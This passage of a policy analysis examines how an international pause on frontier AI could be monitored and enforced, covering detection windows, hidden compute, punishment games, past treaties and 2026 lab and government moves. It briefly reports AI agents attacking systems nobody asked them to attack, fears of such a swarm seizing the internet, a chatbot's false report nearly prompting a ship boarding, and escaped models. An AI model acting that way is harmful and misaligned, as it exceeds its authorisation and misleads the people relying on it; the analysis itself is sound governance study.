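| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's 12-month window shrinks too | 12.4 |
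| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan, the risk of catastrophe during the pause falls from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which raises K to about 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring. When monitoring costs half as much, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. Beyond that limit, the scheduled restart comes before a follower could catch up.

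The closer rivals are in capability, the less time they have to detect and answer a violation. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. If two countries are equal in capability, a cheater is ahead immediately, so monitoring can't deter it unless it needs a sizable lead to gain anything.

### What the dates leave out

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The window shrinks in every variant that starts with one, so that result is more robust than the date. The shrinking comes entirely from the growth of compute, so in this model a pause that also stopped the supply of new chips would keep the window constant.

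The example also assumes that catching up with a paused leader is decisive, which it may not be. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day and goes unanswered for 36 months overtakes the leader. But the leader's research is much faster once it restarts, so it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is enough, for example because the follower can use it before either side builds such AI.

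In Gan's model, the secret program also has all the follower's compute. If inspectors were watching the declared data centers, a cheater would have only the chips it had hidden. Plan A's forecasters expected such a cheater, with 1.5 percent of existing chips, to need more than a decade. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, cutting the follower's compute to 1.5 percent lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to about 26, because diffusion doesn't depend on chips. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much progress a cheater has to make and how much it can learn from others.

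The threat to restart the race can lose credibility if racing is very dangerous. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent in a 36-month pause. With these figures in place of the milder ones in the example, the leader would at first rather let a cheater get ahead than race it. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough, and the countries can then sustain the pause only until month 10.4.

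### The first defector's head start

Speed can also be measured by how much it improves a cheater's odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, consider AI chips with a secure processor that lets the owner prove what the chip has been doing. Two equal powers keep an agreement if

V × (1 − p) × h < 1.

Here V is the value of winning a race relative to keeping the agreement, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and h is the chance that the first to defect wins it. If V is 1.5 and p is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as h is below 0.74. If V is 2 and p is still 10 percent, the limit falls to 0.56. With V at 2 and p at one in three, the limit is 0.75.

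h stays close to one half when the other side responds at once, and a long secret lead raises it. So for a given level of danger, the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest head start.

The need to answer violations in time favors chips that report violations over chips that block them. If the chips only report, a country that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without restriction. If the chips enforce the rules and one country secretly finds a way around them, its rival's chips stay restricted, and removing the restrictions may take a long time. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for breakouts that could succeed within hours, before anyone could respond, but they thought this implausible in 2025.

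Chips that only report, however, leave both sides with large amounts of compute ready for a race, so if the agreement collapses, the race will be very fast. The model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. A country that thought losing was less bad would be more tempted to cheat than the condition implies.

### What inspectors can find

Inspectors could begin by visiting known data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that most of the more technical methods need years of development, but that physical access can often take their place. They recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reviews 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research and finds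 that whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering would be easy to start, while methods of checking what a chip is being used for still need substantial work.

Tracking new chips doesn't reveal the ones already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think closer tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' records could help find some of the rest, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. One program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones.

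A cheater could exploit this by splitting a training run among many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for such sites by their electricity use. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. It would stand out on its own meter, since most businesses use far less power at night. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at thousands of sites, the local utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

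A more careful cheater would put each cluster behind the meter of a large factory or office building. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster this way. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 131 clusters, and Parshall calculates that 2,649 random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 clusters, so the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

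Smaller runs are therefore harder to find. A single 16-chip cluster is enough for a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the same arithmetic, finding it would take about 112,000 inspections a year.

Even a two-year search could deter cheating within a window of several months, because deterrence in Gan's example requires only a 32 percent chance of detection in that window. If inspectors spread their 2,649 yearly visits evenly, they would have about a 57 percent chance of finding part of the larger run within 6.89 months. The bigger obstacle is that Parshall assumes trustworthy meter data and inspections that never overlook a cluster. Those assumptions may be reasonable when a government searches its own country for a private cheater, but a government hiding its own project would control the meters and could steer the inspectors away.

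Research is even harder to detect than training. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. A secret research group could use that little compute to develop methods that get more out of its hidden chips. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code for training runs at monitored data centers. That would keep a cheater from using its discoveries there, but not in a secret data center. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult problem, especially once AI systems can do the research without human experts who might talk.

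### Three or more parties

Gan's game and Aarne and Petrie's both have two players, so their implications for larger groups are inferred, not proved. Every party must have a reason not to cheat, so the shortest window determines how much monitoring the group needs. Every party must also be willing to pay for that monitoring, so the party with the least to gain limits how much the group can have.

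Suppose three labs have the payoffs in Gan's example, and the others would have 12 months to answer a breakout by lab 1, nine to answer one by lab 2 and five to answer one by lab 3. Labs 1 and 2 could deter each other with an m of 0.043. Deterring lab 3 takes an m of 0.077, which is more than the 0.056 that any of them would accept. The three therefore can't sustain a pause, although labs 1 and 2 could if lab 3 weren't in the race.

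A larger group may also tolerate less of a head start. If the value of power is proportional to its amount, winning is worth twice as much as an equal share in a two-party agreement and three times as much as an equal share in a three-party one. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the first of two defectors can then have at most a 56 percent chance of winning under Aarne and Petrie's condition, about 6 points above even odds. With three parties, the limit is 37 percent, only about 4 points above one in three.

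Adding parties also adds monitors, and two labs that watch a third independently will find a breach sooner than one would, if they share what they find. But each may then wait for the other to respond, because restarting is expensive and dangerous and one lab's restart may be enough to contain the cheater. Two months of waiting would take as much of the time available for a response as a two-month restart does. In Gan's example, a delay of that length moves the last workable month from 18.9 to 10.9. The labs could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who restarts first, or by committing to restart together.

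### What to measure

Governments could run tests to replace several of the assumptions with data. They could hide clusters of known sizes and time how long inspectors, including some from a rival country, take to find them. In Gan's example, the average search for a cheater can take up to 31 months at the start of the pause, but only about 19 months by month 18. The two inputs that move Gan's date the most are the cost of monitoring, which the timed searches would also show, and the growth of compute, which governments could estimate from chip production. Drills could show how long a lab needs to restart a paused program.

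Diffusion is harder to measure. Researchers could check how much followers slow down when a leading lab delays a release or stops publishing its methods. If they slow down sharply, they depend on diffusion and would need a long time to catch up with a paused leader. If they hardly slow down, the window is probably not much longer than their lag.

No drill can show how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. In Gan's example, two equally capable countries can't sustain a pause at all if a six-month lead is enough, but they can sustain one for about a year if it takes 12 months.

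## Whether the other parties would carry out the punishment

Even if inspectors catch a secret training run with months left to respond, the other labs still have to decide to punish it, and the punishment they threatened may hurt them as much as the violator. If the violator expects them to back down, the threat will do little to deter it. In the earlier two-firm example with a yearly risk of 10 percent, pacing was worth 10 to each firm and racing 6.7, so after a breach each firm would gain 3.3 by calling off the punitive race.

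When there are three labs, a punishment can also harm an innocent lab that didn't ask for it. And if a response from one lab would be enough, each may leave the punishing to another.

### Punishments the labs would rather cancel

Subgame perfection only requires that no party would gain by backing out of a punishment alone. If everyone else is racing, a lab gains nothing by stopping on its own. But all the labs might gain by stopping together, and since they can talk to one another, one of them will probably suggest it.

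*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) proposes a stricter test for two-party games. The parties' strategies determine how play continues after any sequence of past moves, including a breach. An equilibrium passes the test, and is called weakly renegotiation-proof, if none of these continuations is better for both parties than another. A plan to cooperate until someone cheats and then race forever fails, because both parties would rather go back to cooperating.

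A party will be willing to punish a breach if it does at least as well by punishing as by forgiving. Farrell and Maskin give an example that can be applied to two labs, each choosing whether to hold back or race. Each lab gets 2 if both hold back and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Suppose lab 1 breaks an agreement to hold back, and its penance is to hold back for one round while lab 2 races. Lab 2 gets 3 from this instead of the 2 it would get by forgiving, so it prefers to punish. Lab 1 gains 1 from the breach and loses 3 in the next round, so a discount factor of at least 1/3 deters it. The same discount factor is enough to make lab 1 accept the penance, since refusing only postpones it.

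*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions and fixes it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The penance in this example can be checked directly, without that proof.

Now add a third lab. The payoffs above fit a simple rule, which Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses for any number of countries: each lab that holds back provides a benefit of 3 to every lab, including itself, at a cost to itself of 4. With three labs, the payoffs in one round are:

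| What the labs do | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lab 1 breaks out | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Lab 1 does penance while labs 2 and 3 race | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Lab 1 does penance while only lab 2 races | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The penance now fails because Labs 2 and 3 each get 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving. When they punish, both race, and each loses the benefit of the other's restraint.

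Letting only lab 2 race would still deter lab 1, which loses 3 after gaining 1, and lab 2 would be glad to do it. But lab 3, which did nothing wrong, also loses 3. Lab 3 could pay lab 2 between 1 and 3 to drop the punishment, and both would be better off. Farrell and Maskin had a similar concern. They doubted that their test was adequate for three or more parties because some of the parties might renegotiate without the rest.

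A targeted penalty can give the other parties a reason to carry out the punishment. Suppose labs 2 and 3 control chips that lab 1 needs. After a breach, all three labs resume holding back, but for one round labs 2 and 3 keep lab 1's chips and use them for permitted work. Lab 1 loses 4 and the others gain 1 each, so for that round lab 1 gets 1 and the others get 6 each, more than the 5 they would get by forgiving. If δ is at least 1/4, the penalty deters a breach, and lab 1 would rather accept it than keep racing without the chips.

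The penalty works because labs 2 and 3 profit from imposing it. If withholding the chips instead cost each of them 1 in lost sales, each would get 4 during the punishment and would rather forgive.

### Leaving it to someone else

Sometimes one lab can contain a violator alone. Suppose doing so would lower that lab's payoff by 3, while an unanswered breach would lower every innocent lab's payoff by 5. A single innocent lab would respond, but if there are two, each would prefer that the other do it. When they can't coordinate, they may each respond with a probability of 40 percent, which leaves both indifferent between acting and waiting. There is then a 36 percent chance that neither responds. With three innocent labs, the chance that none responds rises to 46 percent.

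A lab named in advance as the first responder would carry out the punishment if it didn't expect another lab to step in, because it would lose 3 by acting and 5 if no lab acted.

An embargo has a different weakness, because it needs every supplier to take part. If labs 2 and 3 both refuse to sell chips to lab 1, either can make a large profit by selling anyway. The higher the price lab 1 will pay, the more the embargo hurts it and the more tempted the other labs are to sell.

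Punishers with limited resources can achieve more by choosing their targets. *Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment* (Johnson, 2015) shows that a few punishers can move a whole population of defectors to cooperate. This is encouraging for labs that want to stop a race already under way, provided a few of them are willing to punish.

### How many countries a treaty can hold

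Barrett's general model has N identical countries, of which z cooperate. A country that cooperates gets dz − c and one that doesn't gets bz, where b is at most d. If one country cheats and then does penance, each of the others gets b in the punishment round. By forgiving, each would get dN − c. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, which means

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In the example with labs, b and d are 3 and c is 4, so the limit is 7/3. This means that two labs can sustain full cooperation, but three can't, however patient they are.

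With other payoffs, the limit can be much higher. If b and d are 1 and c is 149, as many as 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gains only 1 from the treaty. With the labs' payoffs, 150 cooperating countries would gain 446 each, but at most two can hold a treaty together. When cooperation is worth a great deal, countries that suspend it to punish someone also lose a great deal. The published version, *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett 1999), therefore concludes that three countries are too many to cooperate fully on some problems, while 200 are few enough to do so on others. An earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), uses two different models and is similarly pessimistic about environmental treaties.

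Even if countries always kept the treaties they signed, it wouldn't help much, because they could still refuse to sign. In an example with five countries and the labs' payoffs, two countries sign and get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get only 5, so all three stay out. If either signatory left, the treaty would collapse and both would get nothing, so they stay in. If all five cooperated, each would get 11.

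Barrett assumes that all countries are alike and that outsiders benefit from a treaty as much as members do. The second assumption would only partly hold for an AI agreement. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but members could keep outsiders from getting chips or using the members' most capable systems. Barrett's limit also applies only to full cooperation. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) finds that all countries may be able to join a treaty that requires less of each, because a small obligation takes only a small punishment to enforce. Similarly, three labs might all comply with a looser cap.

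### Making the violator do more

In Barrett's model, countries punish a violator by cutting back their own efforts, which wastes some of the gains from cooperation. The strategies in Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou's *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (2011) avoid this waste by keeping the total effort the same and shifting more of it to the violator.

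Suppose three labs have each agreed to provide 10 units of restraint a round. Each unit lowers the provider's payoff by 2 and adds 1 to every lab's payoff, including its own. Lab 1 provides only 4 units. It saves 12 and loses 6 in benefits, for a gain of 6. In the next round, the labs adjust each target by 1.5 times the difference between that lab's shortfall and the average shortfall. Lab 1 fell short by 6 and the average is 2, so its target rises to 16. The other two labs' targets fall to 7 each.

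The extra effort lowers lab 1's payoff by 12, which deters the breach if δ is at least 1/2. It also raises the payoffs of labs 2 and 3 by 6 each. Because the total is still 30 units, forgiving lab 1 would shift some of the burden back onto them, so they have no reason to agree. The response is also proportional to the breach, so if lab 1 had fallen short by 1 unit, it would owe 1 extra unit in the next round.

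This is a good answer to Barrett when one country's effort can replace another's, as with cuts in carbon emissions, but it fits AI less well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so extra restraint by lab 1 wouldn't make up for labs 2 and 3 moving faster than planned. A lab that has already stopped training can't hold back any further, so the scheme suits a slowdown better than a pause. The scheme also requires a violator to come back and accept its heavier target, which a lab that had gained a decisive lead would probably refuse to do.

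### Punishing an offer to forgive

A proposal to cancel a punishment is an offer, so the parties could treat it as a deviant one. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models renegotiation as a series of actual proposals. In this model, a party may be afraid to propose forgiveness, because the others can respond by switching to a course of play that harms the proposer and rewards whoever refuses.

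The earlier three-lab example shows how this could make the failed penance work. Lab 1 has cheated, and labs 2 and 3 are about to race for a round and get 3 each. Lab 2 could suggest that all three hold back instead, which would give everyone 5. But the labs share an understanding that if lab 3 refuses, lab 2 must hold back alongside lab 1 while lab 3 races alone. Lab 3 would get 6 by refusing, so it would refuse. That would leave lab 2 with 2 instead of 3, so lab 2 doesn't make the suggestion.

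Punishing deviant offers could therefore help after signing, by protecting the punishment of violations. But this protection is fragile, because all three labs would have to know the rule and expect the others to follow it, and lab 2 would have to accept a penalty for proposing something that was better for everyone. It could also protect a pointless punishment, since it deters good proposals as well as bad ones. If all the labs thought the race might kill them, they would be unlikely to retaliate against a lab that called for a truce.

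### Three treaties

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited the size and guns of their warships, including ships not yet designed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, notes that several members later broke the limits, some only in spirit. The treaty set no penalty for this. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later. The other powers responded by building more warships. The punishment was therefore a new arms race that they paid for along with Japan, and it didn't bring Japan back. Still, the limits lasted about 14 years, and Finke considers the treaty a relative success.

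The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a punishment that did less harm to the countries imposing it. Members refuse to trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett explains that this served members' own interests, because if they cut production while still trading freely, factories would move to countries that hadn't joined and the cuts would achieve little. Members also threatened to restrict trade in products made with the chemicals, but never had to do so. When Russia threatened to miss its obligations in the 1990s, the others dissuaded it by hinting that they would restrict its trade.

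Almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, but ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem. According to Barrett, a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The trade measures had to bring in only the countries that would not have wanted a ban on those terms, and rich members paid poor members' costs.

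Members would also have their own reason to enforce a ban on selling AI chips to outsiders, like the one in the 2025 draft treaty. If they limit training at home but let chips go abroad, some of the work will move there, and their sacrifice will achieve less. The ban would do much less to a member that could make its own chips.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its withdrawal before it took effect. The following year, the United States promised it fuel oil and help with two nuclear reactors if it froze its plutonium program. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test.

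The burden of punishing North Korea fell mostly on its neighbors. China, its main trading partner, had to give up trade and feared that the country might collapse. South Korea would have been the first target of retaliation for a military strike. The sanctions hurt North Korea's economy, but the country kept its weapons and built more. No other country has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most probably never wanted nuclear weapons, so their staying is weak evidence that the sanctions deterred anyone.

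The only one of these three punishments that worked also served the interests of the countries imposing it, as the targeted penalty does in the three-lab example. Three treaties are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. For instance, battleships and nuclear weapons gave their owners military power, whereas ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes.

### Leaving with notice

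Finke considers an agreement in which NATO members and China cap the compute used to train an AI system but have no technical means of stopping one another from exceeding the cap. Material penalties would then have little effect on a great power, and its main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

Other countries don't have to force themselves to punish a known cheat with distrust, because refusing it new deals protects them. But the cheat loses only what it would have gained from later cooperation. Finke points out that reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with countries that lack it, which is uncertain. A government that expected its AI to make it dominant would be the most tempted to cheat and would also care less about future deals, so distrust would do the least to deter it.

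A country can also leave a treaty legally, after which it no longer has to comply. The treaties in Finke's survey mostly specify how a single member may leave, and none includes a condition for ending the treaty once its purpose has been achieved.

| Treaty | Notice required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | two years | Japan, ending it for all |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | three months | North Korea |
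| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | three months | none |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | one year, after the first four years | none |
| New START (2010) | three months | none, but Russia suspended participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | one year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | none |

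Several arms treaties require a departing member to cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, but countries still disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate. Many, including the United States, consider North Korea still bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its announced withdrawal.

For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal and a five-year term that members could extend by two years. The notice period addresses the risk that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider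 had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A government that can easily and openly leave an agreement has less reason to cheat in secret, and its notice gives the others time to prepare before it starts training. But a legal withdrawal probably damages its reputation less than a violation would, so it has less to lose by leaving. Barrett argues that a treaty's hardest task is to deter countries from staying out or leaving. The worst a member can do by cheating is to act as if it had left, so a punishment that is big enough to keep it in, and that the others would carry out, can also deter smaller violations.

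### Paying for restraint

The parties could instead reward a lab for holding back. Suppose labs 2 and 3 each make a payment of 1 to lab 1 at the end of every round in which it complies, perhaps because lab 1 would gain the most from breaking out. If lab 1 cheats, labs 2 and 3 keep their money. Unlike a return to racing, this punishment leaves them better off, so they would be happy to carry it out.

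It is hard to get them to pay when lab 1 has complied, since each would save 1 by refusing. Barrett finds that when countries must enforce everything themselves, side payments alone barely increase the cooperation they can sustain. Under the Montreal Protocol, payments to developing countries mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with that of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett suggests that diplomats could have offered to cover India's extra cost of replacing coal, but would also have needed a way to punish India for refusing.

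Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a self-funding reward in which a broker would match labs that could gain by sharing compute, data or research, and charge a fee that goes to alignment research. A lab that went around the broker would lose access to later deals. Suppose a lab makes one deal per period, and each deal is worth 5 to it before it pays its half of a fee of 2. Going around the broker saves the lab 1 once but loses it 4 in every later period, so a discount factor above 0.2 is enough to deter it.

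If the labs applied the same exclusion to breaches of an AI limit, it would hurt the violator most, but the other labs would lose out too, because expelling one of three labs reduces the possible pairs from three to one. The deals would also speed up AI development, which is why Kapelko sets the fee to match the extra danger. If the research funded by the fee made AI more capable as well as safer, the scheme could accelerate the race.

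## What labs and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need a way to gain time. They said the main obstacle is competition, which discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

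The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They promised nothing on behalf of their companies, so rivals had no offer to accept or refuse, and they named no penalty for a company that kept racing.

The statement could still make a later deal easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, firms can race forever because each doubts that the other would ever stop. A public list of signatories from rival labs should reduce that doubt, though signing a statement is easier than slowing down.

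### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, after two things convinced him that AI needed to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

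Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could admit evaluators without a rival's consent, and it committed to do so whatever other labs did. Limits on the rate of progress would require agreement from the other labs and, for legal reasons, help from the government. A global limit would also require China's participation.

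Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed a slowdown. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But neither accepted a specific limit, because Amodei hadn't proposed one. Labs that all want to slow down can still disagree about how much, and would have to bargain over it.

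Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A requirement to test models before release would be harder to get, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. All three would set one rule for everyone, so without side payments the other parties would have little to take away from one that made a greedy offer.

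Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race. This fits the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader is more willing to stop than the laggard. Altman's and Musk's support for the slowdown fits the model less well, but they gave up little by offering it, and a lab that is behind also gains if the leader slows down.

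### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly. On September 18, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had made such an agreement. The consumers are asking for triple damages and a court order, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

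The plaintiffs, who have no leaked documents, say the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." In their account, the offer was Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the three labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had by then spent some weeks working together. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

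Even if the lawsuit fails, it shows why labs have an incentive to act alone. Section 1 covers agreements, so a lab that slows down on its own doesn't break it. American courts also don't treat similar behavior by competitors as proof of an agreement. A lab can therefore slow down and hope that others follow, but it takes a legal risk if it negotiates a joint limit.

Antitrust law is a problem for the bargaining theory. To use Shaked's threats, labs would have to exchange offers, agree on which ones are greedy and decide who benefits when one fails. Each of those conversations could become evidence in court. If two labs punished a third for breaking a limit after signing by jointly refusing to sell it chips, a court might consider the refusal an illegal boycott.

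Congress could pass an exemption, or the government could order the labs to slow down, but the plaintiffs stress that neither has happened. A government that can authorize a limit can usually also enforce it, so a legally secure agreement might no longer have to enforce itself. Governments don't face this legal obstacle when they negotiate with one another.

Some critics doubt that the labs need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. A lab can admit evaluators or delay its own training without an exemption, but a joint speed limit is different because it would restrict competition directly.

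### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The White House announced the same terms but called the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

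The channel is meant for near misses like one earlier in the year. During the conflict with Iran, American military analysts used a chatbot that produced a false report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The military had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped it. CNN revealed the incident two days before the September talks, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Neither government has said that the incident led to the agreement.

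The dialogue required the consent of both the United States and China. Each promised to talk and to warn the other of incidents, but neither accepted a limit on training. By mid-November they hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu adds that they hadn't settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

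The closest thing to a penalty was a suggestion in the Chinese media. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that an oral promise wasn't enough. It said China and the United States should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and how to deal with a party that fails to report one.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the November talks to cover how to test models before release and how to keep humans in control of AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might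 constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific result was reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said after the summit that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The guardrails reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) go further but remain unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the dialogue met separately from the presidents. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for November.

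The two governments have kept chips out of these talks. Huxiu reported that the American trade representative said export controls weren't on the agenda, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that Washington imposed new chip restrictions around the time of the Shenzhen summit. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls. Keeping the controls out of negotiations may preserve the American lead, but it removes the most obvious thing the two countries could trade or withhold from each other.

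The alert channel would do little to enforce a limit on training. A government might warn its rival that a model had escaped, but it wouldn't report its own secret training run.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The Accord doesn't create legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

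The superintelligence accord was a joint promise that required each company's consent. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the accord has no legal penalty for breaking it but leaves open turning the commitments into law. The companies therefore have some reason to fear stricter rules if they ignore it. That threat comes from the government, not from the other labs, and Trump weakened it in September by saying he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the country lose its lead.

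On December 3, the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The deadlines make some violations easy to see, such as a company not having an auditor by the end of the year. But a company could meet every deadline and still develop AI as fast as it can.

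### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

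This is the clearest case in 2026 of one lab acting alone and a rival following. OpenAI followed about nine weeks after Amodei's first essay, and neither lab had made its commitment conditional on the other's. Evaluators also make later agreements easier to check. METR now works inside both labs, so it might notice and report it if either broke a shared limit, provided the terms of its access allow this.

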